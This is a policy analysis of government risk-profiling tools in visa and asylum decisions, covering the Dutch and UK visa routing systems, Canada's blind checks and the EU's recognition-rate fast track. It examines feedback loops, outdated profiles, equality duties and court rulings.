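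When staff enter an application, software first searches for records about the applicant, the person inviting them and any employer. These records come from earlier visa applications and from Dutch immigration, border, deportation and labour-inspection authorities, and may include overstays, asylum claims or forged papers. The software then compares the application with risk profiles, each of which combines at least three of seven characteristics: nationality, age group, gender, marital status, occupation, purpose of travel and place of application. A profile must include both personal details and details of the application, so it can combine nationality and gender with purpose of travel, but it cannot consist only of nationality, age group and gender.

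Each match adds to a score, and a match with records about the people involved always counts for more than a match with a profile. The score determines the recommended track: fast, regular or intensive. Most applications go to the fast track and a small share to the intensive one. The regular track is for cases with no match of either kind. An officer sees the track and a brief description of any match, chooses how closely to examine the file, and makes the decision.

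Officials wrote the if-then rules that determine when a group's history justifies a profile, and the system does not learn by itself. The ministry keeps each profile for at most a month before renewing it, but the data behind it can be up to five years old, so a new profile can still mostly reflect past conditions. For example, if a country changed six months ago and applications arrive at a steady rate, only a tenth of a five-year record describes present conditions.

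Lighthouse Reports' *Ethnic Profiling*, an investigation with the newspaper NRC, gives two example profiles: Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo, and unmarried Nepalese men of about 35 to 40 who wanted tourist visas. According to figures the journalists obtained, as of March 2023 officers had refused 33% of applications on the intensive track and 3.5% on the normal, "low risk" track.

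The gap in refusal rates could be justified, because the intensive track receives people with recorded overstays and forged documents, and officers should refuse more of them. But officers may also refuse more people because they examine them more closely, or because the recommendation itself makes them suspicious. If these refusals then count as evidence for the next profile, some of that evidence will be a result of the system's own sorting.

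Suppose two groups of applicants are equally reliable. Officers refuse 4% of people after a quick look and 12% after a long one, because a long look turns up more gaps in the paperwork. One group starts getting the long look after a single agent sells forged employment letters. The agent then closes down, but the group's refusal rate stays at 12% because its members still get the long look. A rule that creates a profile for any group with a refusal rate above 10% will keep renewing this group's profile, even though the original cause has gone.

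It is unclear how strong this loop is in the Dutch system. The ministry says its profiles draw on all earlier applications and on partners' records, but it doesn't explain how much a past refusal counts. It also argues that intensive treatment can help applicants, since an officer may hold an extra interview to obtain missing information instead of refusing the visa at once. If that happens often, intensive treatment could lower the refusal rate.

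Asylum claims can produce the opposite loop, in which officials drop a profile because it works. If a profile is effective, fewer people who intend to claim asylum get visas, so fewer claims appear in the records. The profile then seems unnecessary, officials drop it, and claims rise again. Refusals in the same data could lead officials to keep a bad profile, even though the profile itself produced them.

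From mid-2022, the Dutch foreign ministry's data protection officer pressed it to stop profiling visa applicants by nationality immediately, Lighthouse Reports found. Officials replied that three experts had judged the practice proportionate. In 2023 the Dutch privacy regulator summoned the foreign minister to explain the system in person, according to DutchNews' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023). The government told the lower house of parliament that an appeal court had accepted distinctions by nationality in risk assessment where they are relevant to the visa decision. Outside reviewers could not determine whether the algorithm was biased. They concluded that this would take further statistical validation, according to an MP quoting them in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse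 Zaken* (2024).

The Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry for *Information Supported Decision*, last changed in March 2025, lists the system as in use since 2017, though Lighthouse Reports gives 2015 as the starting date. The ministry has dashboards for monitoring profiles, matches and tracks, and it compares officers' decisions with the recommended tracks to make sure that officers aren't following the recommendations blindly. Canada's concurrence check is similar, but Canadian officers don't know what the model decided, so their agreement is independent support for it. Because Dutch officers have seen the recommendation, near-total agreement could mean that they are accepting it without thinking for themselves.

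Applicants have had little success testing the system. Serdouni reports in *Nederland weigert visum aan Marokkaanse* that the ministry refused a Moroccan woman a visa in September 2023 without telling her it had used the algorithm. In August 2025 a court in The Hague found that the ministry had not given sufficient reasons for the refusal, and the ministry then had to explain the algorithm's possible influence. On 16 September 2026 the court let the ministry keep the profiles secret from her and her lawyer, because future applicants might use them to tailor their files or might try different consulates. The ministry says she matched no profile, but the court has not yet verified that or ruled on the refusal itself.

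Canada has tried to prevent one part of such a feedback loop. Its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed fraud or other misuse, and IRCC uses these patterns to choose incoming applications for extra verification. In the *Question Period Note*, the department says that it doesn't share the tool's output directly with the officers deciding individual cases, which guards against refusals based on the flag alone. But officers find fraud where they verify documents, so the tool will still tend to select the kinds of application they already check most.

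### Random checks outside the model's routing

A department can test for a feedback loop by giving some applications the same scrutiny whatever the model recommends. Each month it would draw a random sample from all tracks or tiers and hide the model's output from the officers, who would examine every file in the sample to the same standard. In the example of the two equally reliable groups, both would have about the same refusal rate in this sample, and officials would learn that the earlier difference came from unequal scrutiny.

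Officials would not need a huge sample to detect large errors. With 200 cases from each group, they could normally tell a true refusal rate of 12% from one of 4%, but they would need thousands to tell 5% from 4%. If the sample covered all of Canada's tiers, it would also include people like Nadia, whom the current check misses.

Some low-risk applicants would wait longer because of a lottery. That is a real burden, but it is small if the sample is small, and it doesn't fall on one nationality. Giving high-risk applicants light scrutiny is harder to defend, so a department could exclude those with a direct match, such as a recorded overstay, and include only those whom a group profile had flagged.

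Random scrutiny does not solve the selective labels problem, because refused applicants still stay at home. A department can't grant visas by lottery to people its officers believe they must refuse, but it can compare the results of strict and lenient officers. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 similar files at random. The strict one admits 800 people, of whom 10 later overstay, and the lenient one admits 900, of whom 20 do. If the lenient officer would have admitted everyone the strict one admits, the extra 100 visitors account for the extra 10 overstays. Their overstay rate is about 10%, against 1.25% for the people both officers would admit. The method provides no information about people both officers would refuse, and it fails if managers send harder cases to the stricter officer.

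### Choosing how much past data to use

Once officials know that a model is out of date, they have to decide which cases to retrain it on. Recent cases reflect current conditions but are scarce, while the more plentiful older cases may reflect conditions that have since changed.

Suppose a country had an adverse rate of 2% in 10,000 past cases, and the department has 200 cases from after a change of government. If the true rate is now 6%, the old rate is four percentage points too low, while an estimate from the 200 new cases will typically be off by about 1.7 points because of chance, so the new cases are clearly better. If the true rate has risen only to 3%, the old rate is one point too low, but an estimate from the new cases will typically be off by 1.2 points, so discarding the old data would make the estimate worse.

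In the second case, combining the recent and old rates works better than using either alone. Weighting the recent rate at about 40% and the old rate at 60% reduces the typical error to roughly 0.8 points. This agrees with what Bansak and colleagues found when they combined older and newer Dutch employment records.

The right weight depends on how much the country has changed, which is what the department is trying to find out. Bansak and colleagues acknowledge that tuning a model is hard while conditions are shifting. The usual approach is to hold back some past cases and pick the settings that predict them best, but this favours settings that suited the past. Holding back the newest cases is a better test, although with 200 of them the result will depend heavily on chance.

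The best way to update a model also depends on whether the change is sudden or gradual. Bansak and colleagues focus on shifts that build up from thousands or millions of small changes in circumstances. They doubt that analysts can find relationships in the data that stay fixed through such a shift, which is what some rival methods look for. A coup has a date, so officials can compare cases from before and after it, keep the older data for relationships that seem to have survived, and rely on the newer data for the rest. When an economy declines slowly, there is no such date, and it makes more sense to reduce the weight of older cases gradually.

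Canada's blind check can also supply training data for a new model. The current model approves the eligibility of most Tier 1 applicants without an officer's opinion, so a new model trained on those approvals would learn to copy the old one. To avoid this, a department could train only on the 10% of Tier 1 cases that officers re-decide blind, counting each one ten times so that simple applications keep their proper share of the data. In the example country with 40 checks a month, this would supply 480 Tier 1 cases in the first year after a coup.

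## When a country rule goes out of date

Officials need different evidence to show that a rule has missed a review, that it is stale, meaning that the evidence behind it is out of date, and that it gives wrong results. A rule can miss a review without being stale, and a stale rule can still give the right results.

### Overdue, outdated or wrong

Suppose an intelligence officer wrote a profile in January 2024 that flags staff from Nadia's hospital for closer scrutiny. The officer had found forged bank statements in 12 of the last 150 applications from the hospital's staff (8%), compared with 1% among similar applicants elsewhere. The officer scheduled a review of the profile for July.

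If nobody reviews the profile by the end of July, the review is overdue. But if the forgeries are continuing at the same rate, the profile is still as useful as before.

The evidence for a country rule is out of date if conditions have changed since officials collected it. Suppose a profile relies on 2023 figures for forged documents, and police arrested the forger in March. If a reviewer rereads those figures in July and approves the profile for another year, the outdated rule stays in force even though the review was on time.

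The profile is wrong if the people it matches are no more likely to send forged statements than similar applicants who don't match it. To find out, a reviewer has to use recent cases and compare hospital staff who applied after March with those similar applicants. Out-of-date profiles will often be wrong, but not always, because another forger may have taken over the business.

A profile can also be wrong from the start, even if its evidence is new and it is reviewed on time. Neal describes one that covered anyone born in a region of tens of thousands of square kilometres. The software searched for place names as applicants had typed them, and he thought officials were unlikely to have loaded every place in the region. Names from another alphabet can also have several English spellings, so two people from the same town could take different routes because they spelled its name differently.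 Newer asylum data would not reveal this fault.

A narrow profile affects fewer people, but it is harder to tell when it has stopped working, because the test needs a fair number of cases. Suppose 6% of visa recipients who matched a profile used to claim asylum, and the rate has since fallen to 2%. If 150 of them arrive in a year, the reviewer should expect about three claims instead of nine. At the old rate, there would be three or fewer claims in only about one year in 50, so the fall would be fairly clear. If only 50 arrive, the reviewer should expect one claim instead of three. At the old rate, there would be one claim or none in about one year in five, so the fall could plausibly be chance.

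### How a nationality gets into a profile

The UK's routing tool, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), can single out a nationality for closer scrutiny only if that nationality is on the minister's list, so a change abroad can't affect a profile until the list is updated to reflect it.

Neal reports that when officials use refusals to decide which countries belong on the list, they consider both the number of refusals and how the country compares with the global average. A country might therefore join or leave the list because other countries' figures changed. Once the minister has approved the list, visa staff or intelligence officers can propose a profile. The visitor guidance, the Home Office's *Complexity Application Routing Solution* (2023), requires objective statistics and a rational link to the data that put the country on the list. It also requires an equality impact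 assessment, which sets out how the profile would affect groups protected by discrimination law. A director approves the assessment, and a central team clears the profile.

For student visas, the Home Office's *Complexity Application Routing Solution* (2023) sets the same conditions and also bars the deputy director from delegating approval of the assessment.

When a country leaves the list, any profile that names it loses its legal basis, even if the evidence for the profile is strong. Officials therefore need to recheck the profiles each time they update the list.

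Officials told Neal that they refreshed the list twice a year. Internal instructions showed refreshes on 30 April, 20 August and 26 November 2021, and then on 19 August 2022. The intervals averaged about five months, which met the twice-yearly target, but the last one was nearly nine months. Travel restrictions ended in late 2021 and early 2022, and demand for visitor visas in some markets ran as much as 700% above forecast. Officials kept the same list through the months when the mix of applicants was probably changing fastest.

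The list wasn't necessarily wrong just because the refresh was late. The countries on it and the changes made in August 2022 are not public, and if there were few changes, the delay did little harm. But nothing happens automatically when a refresh is late. The minister's authorisation lasts until someone revokes it, and the old list applies until officials replace it.

### What the 2023 inspection counted

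Department policy also required visa staff to meet immigration enforcement colleagues every month and confirm that each profile was still accurate and valid. Neal tested this by asking for every profile in use on 31 December 2022. The Home Office sent 42, which he counted as 45 because one covered four low-risk nationalities.

Nineteen of the 45 had a review date in the future, 13 had a date that had passed, and 13 recorded no date but did state how often a review should happen. The overdue reviews were 47.5 weeks late on average and 65 weeks late at most, so at least eight of them must have been more than six months late.

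The equality assessments were more up to date. Of these, 34 were not yet due for review, ten were overdue, and one had no review date but was only four months old. In seven cases, both the profile and its assessment were overdue.

These findings don't show how many profiles were out of date. Some of the documents recorded that officials had refreshed the data, and Neal's team read only the more recent minutes of the monthly meetings, so officials may have carried out reviews without noting them in the profiles. Neal concluded that either the process for reviewing equality assessments was failing or staff weren't recording it. The 19 profiles with future review dates may also have been out of date, because a scheduled review doesn't show how old the evidence is.

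His team also sampled 100 applications and found that the tool had routed 96 correctly. In three, the initial route was right but officers should have changed it later, and in one the route was wrong. These results show that staff and software mostly applied the rules as written. The test would not detect an outdated profile, because the inspectors checked whether each application followed the current rules, not whether those rules still fit current conditions.

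The Home Office (2023) replied that it had analysed all the profiles and their equality assessments immediately after the inspection. It found that the evidence justified every one of them, changed none, and set new review dates. If the analysis was sound, a profile can still be justified a year after its review was due.

But the department was checking its own work, and it gave no figures or method. An outsider can't tell whether reviewers compared recent applicants who matched each profile with similar people who didn't, or reread the original justification. A result of no changes is surprising so soon after international travel had restarted. The profiles left in place also included the six-month-visa profile, described earlier, that Neal had found too broad.

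Recent work on the tool partly excuses the department. The Home Office had held a three-day workshop on it in December 2022, and says that a review that month identified new risks and updated existing ones. Nine of the equality assessments that inspectors saw, and the profiles they supported, dated from that December. Reviewers had little reason to change profiles that were a few weeks old, but this doesn't apply to the ones that were a year late.

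### Updates that left the paperwork behind

The Home Office sometimes changed its rules when conditions changed, but without updating the documents meant to explain and justify them. To offset the pandemic, for example, it had extended the tool's credit for compliant travel from five years to seven. It told Neal that this was entirely reasonable in the circumstances and that it would revisit the period in a review already under way. Neal accepted that the department should adjust its criteria when risks change, but objected that neither the published policy nor the tool's equality assessment, which was due for review in May 2022, reflected the longer period.

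Because of the omission, an applicant who had last visited Britain six years earlier could not have known from the policy that the trip counted. The longer period helps people who were old enough and rich enough to travel before the pandemic, but not first-time travellers like Nadia. That difference may be acceptable as a result of correcting a two-year gap, but equality assessments are meant to examine this kind of effect.

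The adjustment also needs an end date. Looking back seven years is a sensible correction for the pandemic, but from early 2027 a five-year period will no longer include the main travel restrictions. After that, the seven-year period will be out of date unless someone has found another reason to keep it.

Something similar happened with a rule about age. In July 2022 officials assessed its use at a single overseas application centre, where it sent applicants in one age group to the non-complex route. By the time of the inspection the department was using the rule worldwide, but it had not extended the assessment or mentioned the rule in its published policy. Meanwhile, two risk profiles treated being in the same age group as a sign of risk. The Home Office told Neal that asylum data supported the general rule, that it had accepted the remaining risk, and that a particular nationality could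 be an exception. A general rule can have exceptions, but the assessment covered only one centre, and a group that is low-risk there may not be low-risk everywhere. The department promised to amend the assessment.

### Country rules outside the tool

Staff who found the official profiles too slow or too burdensome made their own rules. At one decision-making centre, Neal's inspectors found a shared digital notebook that guided officers' extra checks. He considered some entries to be effectively risk profiles, and some used protected characteristics without any equality assessment. Centres had also built their own toolkits, such as lists of suspicious bank account numbers. When staff explored using a single notebook across all centres, the department's lawyers were unhappy with some of the sources. The local versions stayed in use, so the scrutiny an applicant received could depend on which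 office handled the file.

The notebook also contained an intelligence alert about what Neal called a real and present threat to immigration control. He couldn't see why officials had not built such risks into CARS, where someone would have had to assess them.

The bluntest local rule that inspectors found required officers at one centre to refer every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker. The official table of checks allowed, but did not require, extra checks on first-time travellers of any nationality. Neal could not satisfy himself that the centre's practice had a legal basis. The rule also treated more than 50 countries as one, and no event in any of them would have been a reason to change it.

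Managers also changed how official profiles worked. One set of profiles required extra checks on applicants of a particular nationality before an officer saw the file. Because these checks created a lot of work, managers told officers to read the file first and order the checks only if they were inclined to grant the visa. A senior manager had approved the change, and it probably saved work on applications that would have been refused anyway. But officers could now refuse people without the checks that might have cleared them.

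Unofficial rules tend to last because nothing prompts anyone to reconsider them. As described earlier, allocators at one centre began to ignore the tool's results for certain overseas application centres. Administrative officers then had none of those cases to pass up or approve, so their decisions could not show whether the practice was still necessary.

Officers also apply rules from memory. One administrative officer told inspectors that if an application had, for example, three of the indicators used in the risk profiles, the instinct was to refer it upward even though the tool had rated it non-complex. An officer who works this way can keep applying a profile after the department has withdrawn it. By 2025 staff were also receiving emailed "newsflashes" about new trends, and "country leads" ran online chats with live updates on events such as political changes and earthquakes. These updates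 reach officers faster than a new profile would, but officers told Tuckett's inspectors that the emails were easy to overlook and that it wasn't always clear whether an old one still applied.

The official process could also reject well-supported profiles. Immigration Intelligence staff told Neal's team that they had proposed profiles for one nationality applying at one application centre, supported by strong evidence and extensive data. The managers responsible for CARS turned the proposal down as too narrow. This is hard to reconcile with the approval of a profile that Neal thought too broad, and he doesn't report the managers' reasoning in detail. They may have had practical reasons, since each profile needs its own equality assessment however few people it matches, and a small group yields too few cases to show when the profile has stopped working. But a precise profile flags fewer innocent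 applicants, and staff who believe in a rejected pattern can still record it unofficially in a notebook.

The Home Office accepted the inspection's recommendations. It reminded staff to follow only published guidance and to clear any local guidance with central policy teams first. A new fortnightly meeting would review the tool's performance and consider new profiles. The department also planned an "emerging risk framework" for May 2023 to identify threats earlier.

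### More than 200 profiles

By mid-2025 the department was using at least 200 visitor profiles and another 50 to 70 for long-term students. Senior officials authorised each one. They had to review a new profile within six months and then, if it hadn't changed, every 12 months, or sooner if a new trend appeared. Reviewing 200 profiles once a year means about four reviews a week. Tuckett found that every current profile his inspectors received had a clear rationale and a detailed equality assessment. He doesn't give the number of late reviews in his account of the profiles, so it is unclear whether the department has improved on its 2022 record.

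Annual reviews leave long delays even when everyone meets the deadline. If a reviewer approves a profile on 1 January 2025 using asylum claims from 2024, that evidence will be between one and two years old just before the next review. Meanwhile, visa staff receive daily asylum updates and a weekly report of fingerprint matches. In the foreword to Tuckett's report, Bolt wrote of an "inevitable time-lag" in amending policies and profiles. Some delay is inevitable, because people claim asylum only after they have travelled, but the department chose the interval between reviews.

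In November 2023 the department set up a Central Risk team to reduce the number of asylum claims by people who had received visas. The team develops the profiles and chairs meetings on high-risk nationalities. It has also tried to standardise extra checks, which could address some of the differences between centres that the notebooks caused.

The team's purpose gives it more reason to add profiles than to withdraw them. An unnecessary profile makes applicants wait but doesn't increase asylum claims, whereas withdrawing a useful one might. There is no direct evidence that this has affected decisions, and the number of profiles may have grown to 200 only because intelligence improved or profiles became narrower.

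On a monthly call, staff working on different visa routes found that visitor applications from one country had fallen while seasonal worker applications from there had risen. Tuckett reports that such a pattern could mean people see one route as easier than another. A reviewer who looked only at visitor visas might see fewer matches and conclude that a profile for that country was out of date, when the people it described had moved to a different route and could move back.

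Reviewers also have to work with incomplete evidence. The profiles exclude overstaying because departure records are not trusted, and managers gave Tuckett's inspectors some reasons why. A transport operator had once confused Niger with Nigeria, and the system still listed an international figure as a "probable overstayer" because it had no record of departure, although the person had since appeared in news broadcasts abroad. Excluding such data protects applicants from false suspicion, but it also prevents reviewers from seeing a country's overstaying rise or fall unless the overstayers also claim asylum.

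The asylum data has gaps as well. The inspectors sampled the files of 100 overstayers and found that 85 had claimed asylum, but staff had updated only 56 of the 100 central visa records to show the claim or the overstay. A reviewer who relies on those records will miss some cases. If staff update records more reliably for some nationalities than for others, a difference between two countries may come partly from how the records were kept.

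### The short-term student surge

The department's clearest recent response to a sudden change concerned the short-term student visa and didn't involve CARS. This visa lets people study English in the UK for between six and 11 months. Applications rose from 884 in the second quarter of 2024 to 5,569 in the fourth, far beyond the normal seasonal increase. Officers judged many of them to be poor quality, and managers saw growing abuse of the route.

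The Immigration Rules for this route contained no test of whether an applicant was a genuine student, so officers who suspected abuse found it hard to refuse someone whose application contained no fraudulent information. Better routing would not have helped, because executive officers already decided every application. Visa managers worked with policy staff to change the rules, and from 9 April 2025 applicants had to satisfy an officer that they genuinely intended to take the course and leave afterwards. Staff told Tuckett's inspectors that the change made refusals simpler.

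The rule changed about nine months after the start of the period in which managers identified the abuse. In the quarter that began in April 2025, applications fell to 1,369, still 55% more than a year earlier. The new test does not account for the whole fall. Refusals had been rising since the third quarter of 2024, as officers used the powers they already had under the old rules, and about 90% of the year's 13,780 applications arrived before the quarter in which the change took effect. Officers refused 9,593 applications that year, and most of those refusals probably came before the new test.

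Some evidence supports their suspicions. Between January 2024 and June 2025 the department overturned 391 short-term student refusals after administrative reviews. A senior manager said that a "very high percentage" of the people who then received visas later claimed asylum, but gave no figure. A trade body for English-language course providers said that 97% of its members' short-term students left at the end of their courses. Both statements could be true if most of the abuse involved either applicants whom officers refused or a minority of providers.

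Unlike a country profile, the new test applied to every nationality, so officials could act before a country was on the minister's list or had a new profile. But all genuine students had to meet it, including those from countries that had nothing to do with the surge.

### Updating quickly without discriminating

The Equality Act requires public bodies to give "due regard" to eliminating discrimination. Neal summarises the principles that courts have developed, under which officials must consider this from the start, keep considering it, and record what they decide. The duty doesn't dictate an outcome, but officials can't add a nationality to a profile in response to recent news and leave the assessment for later.

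There are good reasons for that restraint. Evidence about a country is usually weakest in the first weeks after a crisis, when there are few cases and officers are alarmed. The people affected can't see the profile, so they can't point out its mistakes. And the minister's permission to treat nationalities differently is based on particular data.

Delaying an update also does harm, because new forgeries can get through and honest applicants still face closer scrutiny while the profile is out of date. That scrutiny is an equality problem, because a nationality profile is justified only by its evidence. An official who leaves an outdated profile in place therefore isn't being cautious about discrimination. The Home Office's equality guidance, as Neal quotes it, describes the duty as a continuing one and says updating matters most when new evidence reveals something significant.

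Equality assessments probably do not cause most of the delay either. The department finished nine of them in December 2022 alone. At about the same time, it was considering nine new factors for its multiple-factor test, chosen from 17 candidates after legal advice. It planned another equality assessment before adopting them. A test with nine factors, apparently the same ones, was in force by 25 April 2023, about four months after the workshop. The list that went nearly nine months without a refresh and the profiles that were a year overdue waited longer, and officials could shorten those delays without weakening any safeguard.

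Speed does not help if the assessment is poor. Neal thought the ten assessments his team sampled were generally very good, and he found that on balance the department was complying with equality law. But five of the ten cited Wikipedia for statistics. One used an article about the population of a different country, and another appeared to rely on a website of teaching materials for schoolchildren. The sampled assessments also predicted minimal effects on customer service, although complex cases plainly took longer. When inspectors asked a manager how the design of CARS had taken account of the equality duty, the manager answered, "It's in the EIA" (the equality impact assessment). Managers who treat the document as proof of compliance are unlikely to notice when its contents go out of date.

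The unofficial notebooks are another argument against a slow official process. Staff who couldn't get a risk into CARS acted on it anyway, without any assessment. Nobody wrote a thorough assessment, and a short one based on recent figures would have protected applicants better than none.

How much assessment a change needs should depend partly on whether it adds or removes a nationality. Removing a nationality from a profile reduces the discrimination that needed authorising, so officials can reasonably act on modest evidence and complete the paperwork soon afterwards. When they add one, they should assess the change first, match as few people as the evidence allows, and set a date on which the profile lapses unless someone renews it with new data. At the end of 2022, an overdue CARS profile stayed in force instead of lapsing.

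Automatic expiry could let a useful profile lapse because a reviewer was ill or busy, and staff who fear this may renew every profile without checking it. Renewal also doesn't guarantee that a profile is current, since the monthly renewals in the Dutch visa system can rely on data up to five years old. An expiry date therefore works only if renewal requires recent cases, including some that don't match the profile, so that the reviewer can compare the two groups.

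## Fixed country statistics and exceptions for sudden change

Neal found that reviews of some UK profiles were a year late. A rule that uses new official figures every year would avoid that problem, and the European Union now has one for asylum claims. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024) requires national authorities to speed up a claim if 20% or fewer of the EU's first decisions on applicants of the same nationality granted protection. They must use the latest yearly data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The rule began to apply on 12 June 2026, though Peers (2026), in *Asylum Pact 2.0*, notes that states could adopt it from late February.

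The percentage, called the recognition rate, counts both refugee status and subsidiary protection, which covers people who are not refugees but would face serious harm, such as torture, at home. A low rate changes the procedure but not the legal test for protection. The authority has three months to decide instead of the usual six. A rejected applicant has five to ten days to appeal, depending on the country, instead of two weeks to a month. People who apply at the EU's external border without a right to enter must normally wait there for up to 12 weeks while officials examine their claims. Everyone still gets an individual examination, but someone who has just fled a coup has less time to find evidence and a lawyer.

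Since 2016, Sweden has used a separate track for nationalities with low recognition rates, according to the Asylum Information Database (AIDA, 2024). AIDA's *Accelerated procedure* cites the country list for that track, which dates from May 2021 and was revised in April 2024. The EU's yearly figures should be newer than that list.

### Who decides that a country has changed

An authority should not speed up a claim if it judges that conditions in the country have changed significantly since Eurostat published the data. It should also make an exception for people whom the national rate doesn't represent, such as a persecuted minority from a mostly peaceful country.

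The "determining authority", the national body that decides asylum claims, judges whether there has been a significant change. Twenty-six states apply the rule, so 26 authorities could reach different conclusions about the same coup. The article that contains the exception does not define "significant" or set a deadline for noticing a change.

The only evidence the exception names is a guidance note from the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA). If a note shows a significant change, authorities must use it "as a reference", but they don't have to follow it. They can also act without a note. EUAA develops its guidance with senior officials from the member states, and its management board endorses the result. This process gives a note some weight, but probably makes it too slow for the first days after a coup.

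The wording also leaves a gap at the start of each year. The European Commission's *Communication on a publication of the specific list of third countries* (2026), a letter to Estonia's ambassador, gives 24 April 2026 as the publication date of the 2025 data. A war that broke out in February 2026 would not affect the 2025 rate or be a change "since the publication", so the exception, read literally, would not cover people fleeing it. An authority could argue that the war had become much worse since April, or use its separate power to move complex cases to the ordinary procedure. Legislators could have closed the gap by counting changes since the end of the year the data cover.

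### A coup two months after publication

Suppose that 8% of decisions on people from one country granted protection in 2025, and that the army seizes power there on 24 June 2026. If Eurostat keeps to the same timetable, the dates are:

- 24 April 2026: Eurostat publishes the 2025 rate of 8%.
- 24 June 2026: the coup.
- 31 December 2026: the last day on which a decision counts towards the 2026 rate.
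- 24 April 2027: Eurostat publishes the 2026 rate.

If nobody invokes the exception, the old rate applies for ten months after the coup. By the end of that period, the decisions the rate is based on are between 16 and 28 months old.

The new rate may not solve the problem, because it combines decisions from before and after the coup. If authorities make 1,000 decisions in each half of 2026 and the first-half rate stays at 8%, more than 32% of second-half decisions must be positive to bring the annual rate above 20%.

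Authorities may also pause decisions, as most did for Syrians in December 2024. According to EUAA's *Managing caseloads and assessing applications for international protection*, they waited until the situation was clearer and restarted at different times in 2025. If authorities in the example made only 200 decisions after the coup, half of them positive, the rate for 2026 would be 180 out of 1,200, or 15%. The country would stay below the threshold until April 2028, 22 months after the coup, so a pause meant to prevent premature refusals would keep the fast track in place for an extra year.

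An authority that invokes the exception can help people already waiting at the border, because the regulation's preamble says the border procedure should stop when the reason for it no longer applies. If the authority ignores a coup, a judge can still take it into account, provided the applicant met the short deadline for appeal, because courts must examine the facts as they stand at the time of the appeal.

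Recognition rates can change substantially within a few years. According to EUAA's *Recognition Rates*, the rate for Haitians rose from 16% in 2021 to 89% in 2025. If the rule had existed in 2022, authorities would have started that year's Haitian claims on the fast track.

### What has happened since June 2026

The exception can only take people off the fast track. A country whose rate falls below the threshold isn't added until the next yearly figures come out. The main example is Syrians, whose rate was 90% in 2024, 28% in 2025 and 19% in the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure keeps them outside the rule until at least spring 2027. The rate for Colombians tripled, from 5% in 2025 to 15% in the first half of 2026, but is still below the threshold.

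EUAA calculates that 56% of applications in the first half of 2026 came from people whose nationality has a low recognition rate or whose country EU law treats as safe. This is the share the rule could cover, and it does not measure how many people went through the faster procedure. The agency does not mention any use of the significant-change exception in its account, but its figures end less than three weeks after the rule took effect.

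Greece's migration ministry told reporters that applicants without a "refugee profile" have been confined since June until officials reject and deport them. Proto Thema's *«Βουτιά» στα ποσοστά αναγνώρισης ασύλου* reports the ministry's account, including a fall in Greek recognition rates from 72% in 2024 to 37% in the first eight months of 2026. The ministry attributes the fall partly to quick rejections on administrative grounds and to closer attention to safe countries that applicants had crossed. Afghans and Sudanese used to receive protection in nearly all cases and now receive it in fewer than 70%. A recognition rate can therefore fall because a host government has changed its policy, even if conditions have not improved in the country people left.

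The EU average also depends on how many decisions each state makes. In the first half of 2026, Germany made about 29,000 of the almost 45,000 decisions on Syrians and granted protection in 7% of them, while Italy granted it in 90% and France in 74%. If Germany had made half as many decisions and each country's protection rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 25% instead of 19%. These figures include Switzerland and Norway, which the legal rate excludes. Whether the rate crosses the 20% line could therefore depend on how many cases Germany decides. EUAA warns against treating differences between national rates as proof that states judge the same cases differently, because the applicants differ too.

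Governments may let many applicants stay even when the recognition rate for their country is low. EUAA's statistics count national forms of protection, which many Venezuelans receive, as negative decisions. Venezuelans had an official rate of 2.2% in 2025, yet The Brussels Times' *EU asylum approvals fall 18% as humanitarian protection rises* reports that they made up 16% of everyone granted protection status in the EU that year. The rate also excludes successful appeals. About 21% of the 170,175 final decisions after appeal or review in 2025 granted some kind of status.

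The rule could also reinforce itself, like the Dutch visa profiles. If applicants on the fast track lose more often because they have less time to gather evidence, their refusals would lower their country's acceptance rate and help keep the country on the fast track.

### Safe-country lists

EU law has a second route to the fast track, based on a judgement about the country. A safe country of origin is one whose laws and political conditions show no persecution and no real risk of serious harm. Applicants can argue that the country isn't safe for them. The common EU list, in force since 12 June 2026, names Bangladesh, Colombia, Egypt, India, Kosovo, Morocco and Tunisia. It also covers candidates for EU membership, unless they are at war, are under EU sanctions over fundamental rights, or have a recognition rate above 20% for their applicants. States may keep their own lists, and the European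 Migration Network counted 19 countries that had one.

The significant-change exception has limited effect because the recognition-rate and safe-list routes are separate. Suppose the coup happens in Tunisia, which had a recognition rate of 4.9% in 2025. If an authority invokes the exception, that rate no longer requires it to hold Tunisians in the border procedure. But Tunisia is still on the safe list, so the authority must still speed up each claim unless the applicant shows that the presumption of safety is wrong in his or her case, or the case is too complex. It may also choose to keep Tunisians at the border.

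To change the common list quickly, the Commission must assess the country and suspend it for six months if it no longer qualifies. The European Parliament's *Establishment of a list of safe countries of origin at Union level* adds that the suspension can cover all or part of the designation. States cannot put a suspended country on their national lists. The suspension lapses unless the Commission proposes a law within three months to remove the country permanently. If it does, it can extend the suspension twice, by six months each time.

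The suspension also ends if Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have not adopted the proposal within 15 months. If the Commission suspended Tunisia on 24 July 2026 and made its proposal on 24 October, the deadline would be 24 January 2028. Tunisia would then count as safe again, and applicants would lose the protection of the suspension, even if the generals were still in power and nobody had found that conditions had improved.

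Different rules apply to candidates for EU membership. The Commission exempted Ukraine on the day the list took effect, but the war there was more than four years old, so the exemption shows little about how fast the system would react to a new one. Peers points out that the Commission needs the Council's approval to remove a candidate because of indiscriminate violence. The reason given in the preamble is the effect on foreign relations, which has no bearing on whether civilians are in danger.

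### Courts and outdated designations

Judges have done more to make states re-examine their lists of safe countries than those who draw up the lists. In October 2024, in case C-406/22, the EU Court of Justice considered the Czech Republic's designation of Moldova as safe. Moldova had declared an emergency and invoked its right to depart from parts of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court held that the authorities had to examine whether this called the designation into question, although it did not end the designation automatically. It also held that a court hearing an asylum appeal must raise a breach of the conditions for designation if there is evidence of one in the file, even if the applicant hasn't raised it.

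In August 2025 the Court went further in the joined cases C-758/24 and C-759/24, known as *Alace*, which arose from Italy's transfer of asylum seekers to Albania. Italy had made its list by statute, but the Court ruled that national judges must still be able to review whether a listed country meets the conditions. Applicants and judges must have access to the sources behind the designation, and judges may consult other sources. After a coup, a judge could compare the government's evidence with current reports without waiting for ministers to update the list.

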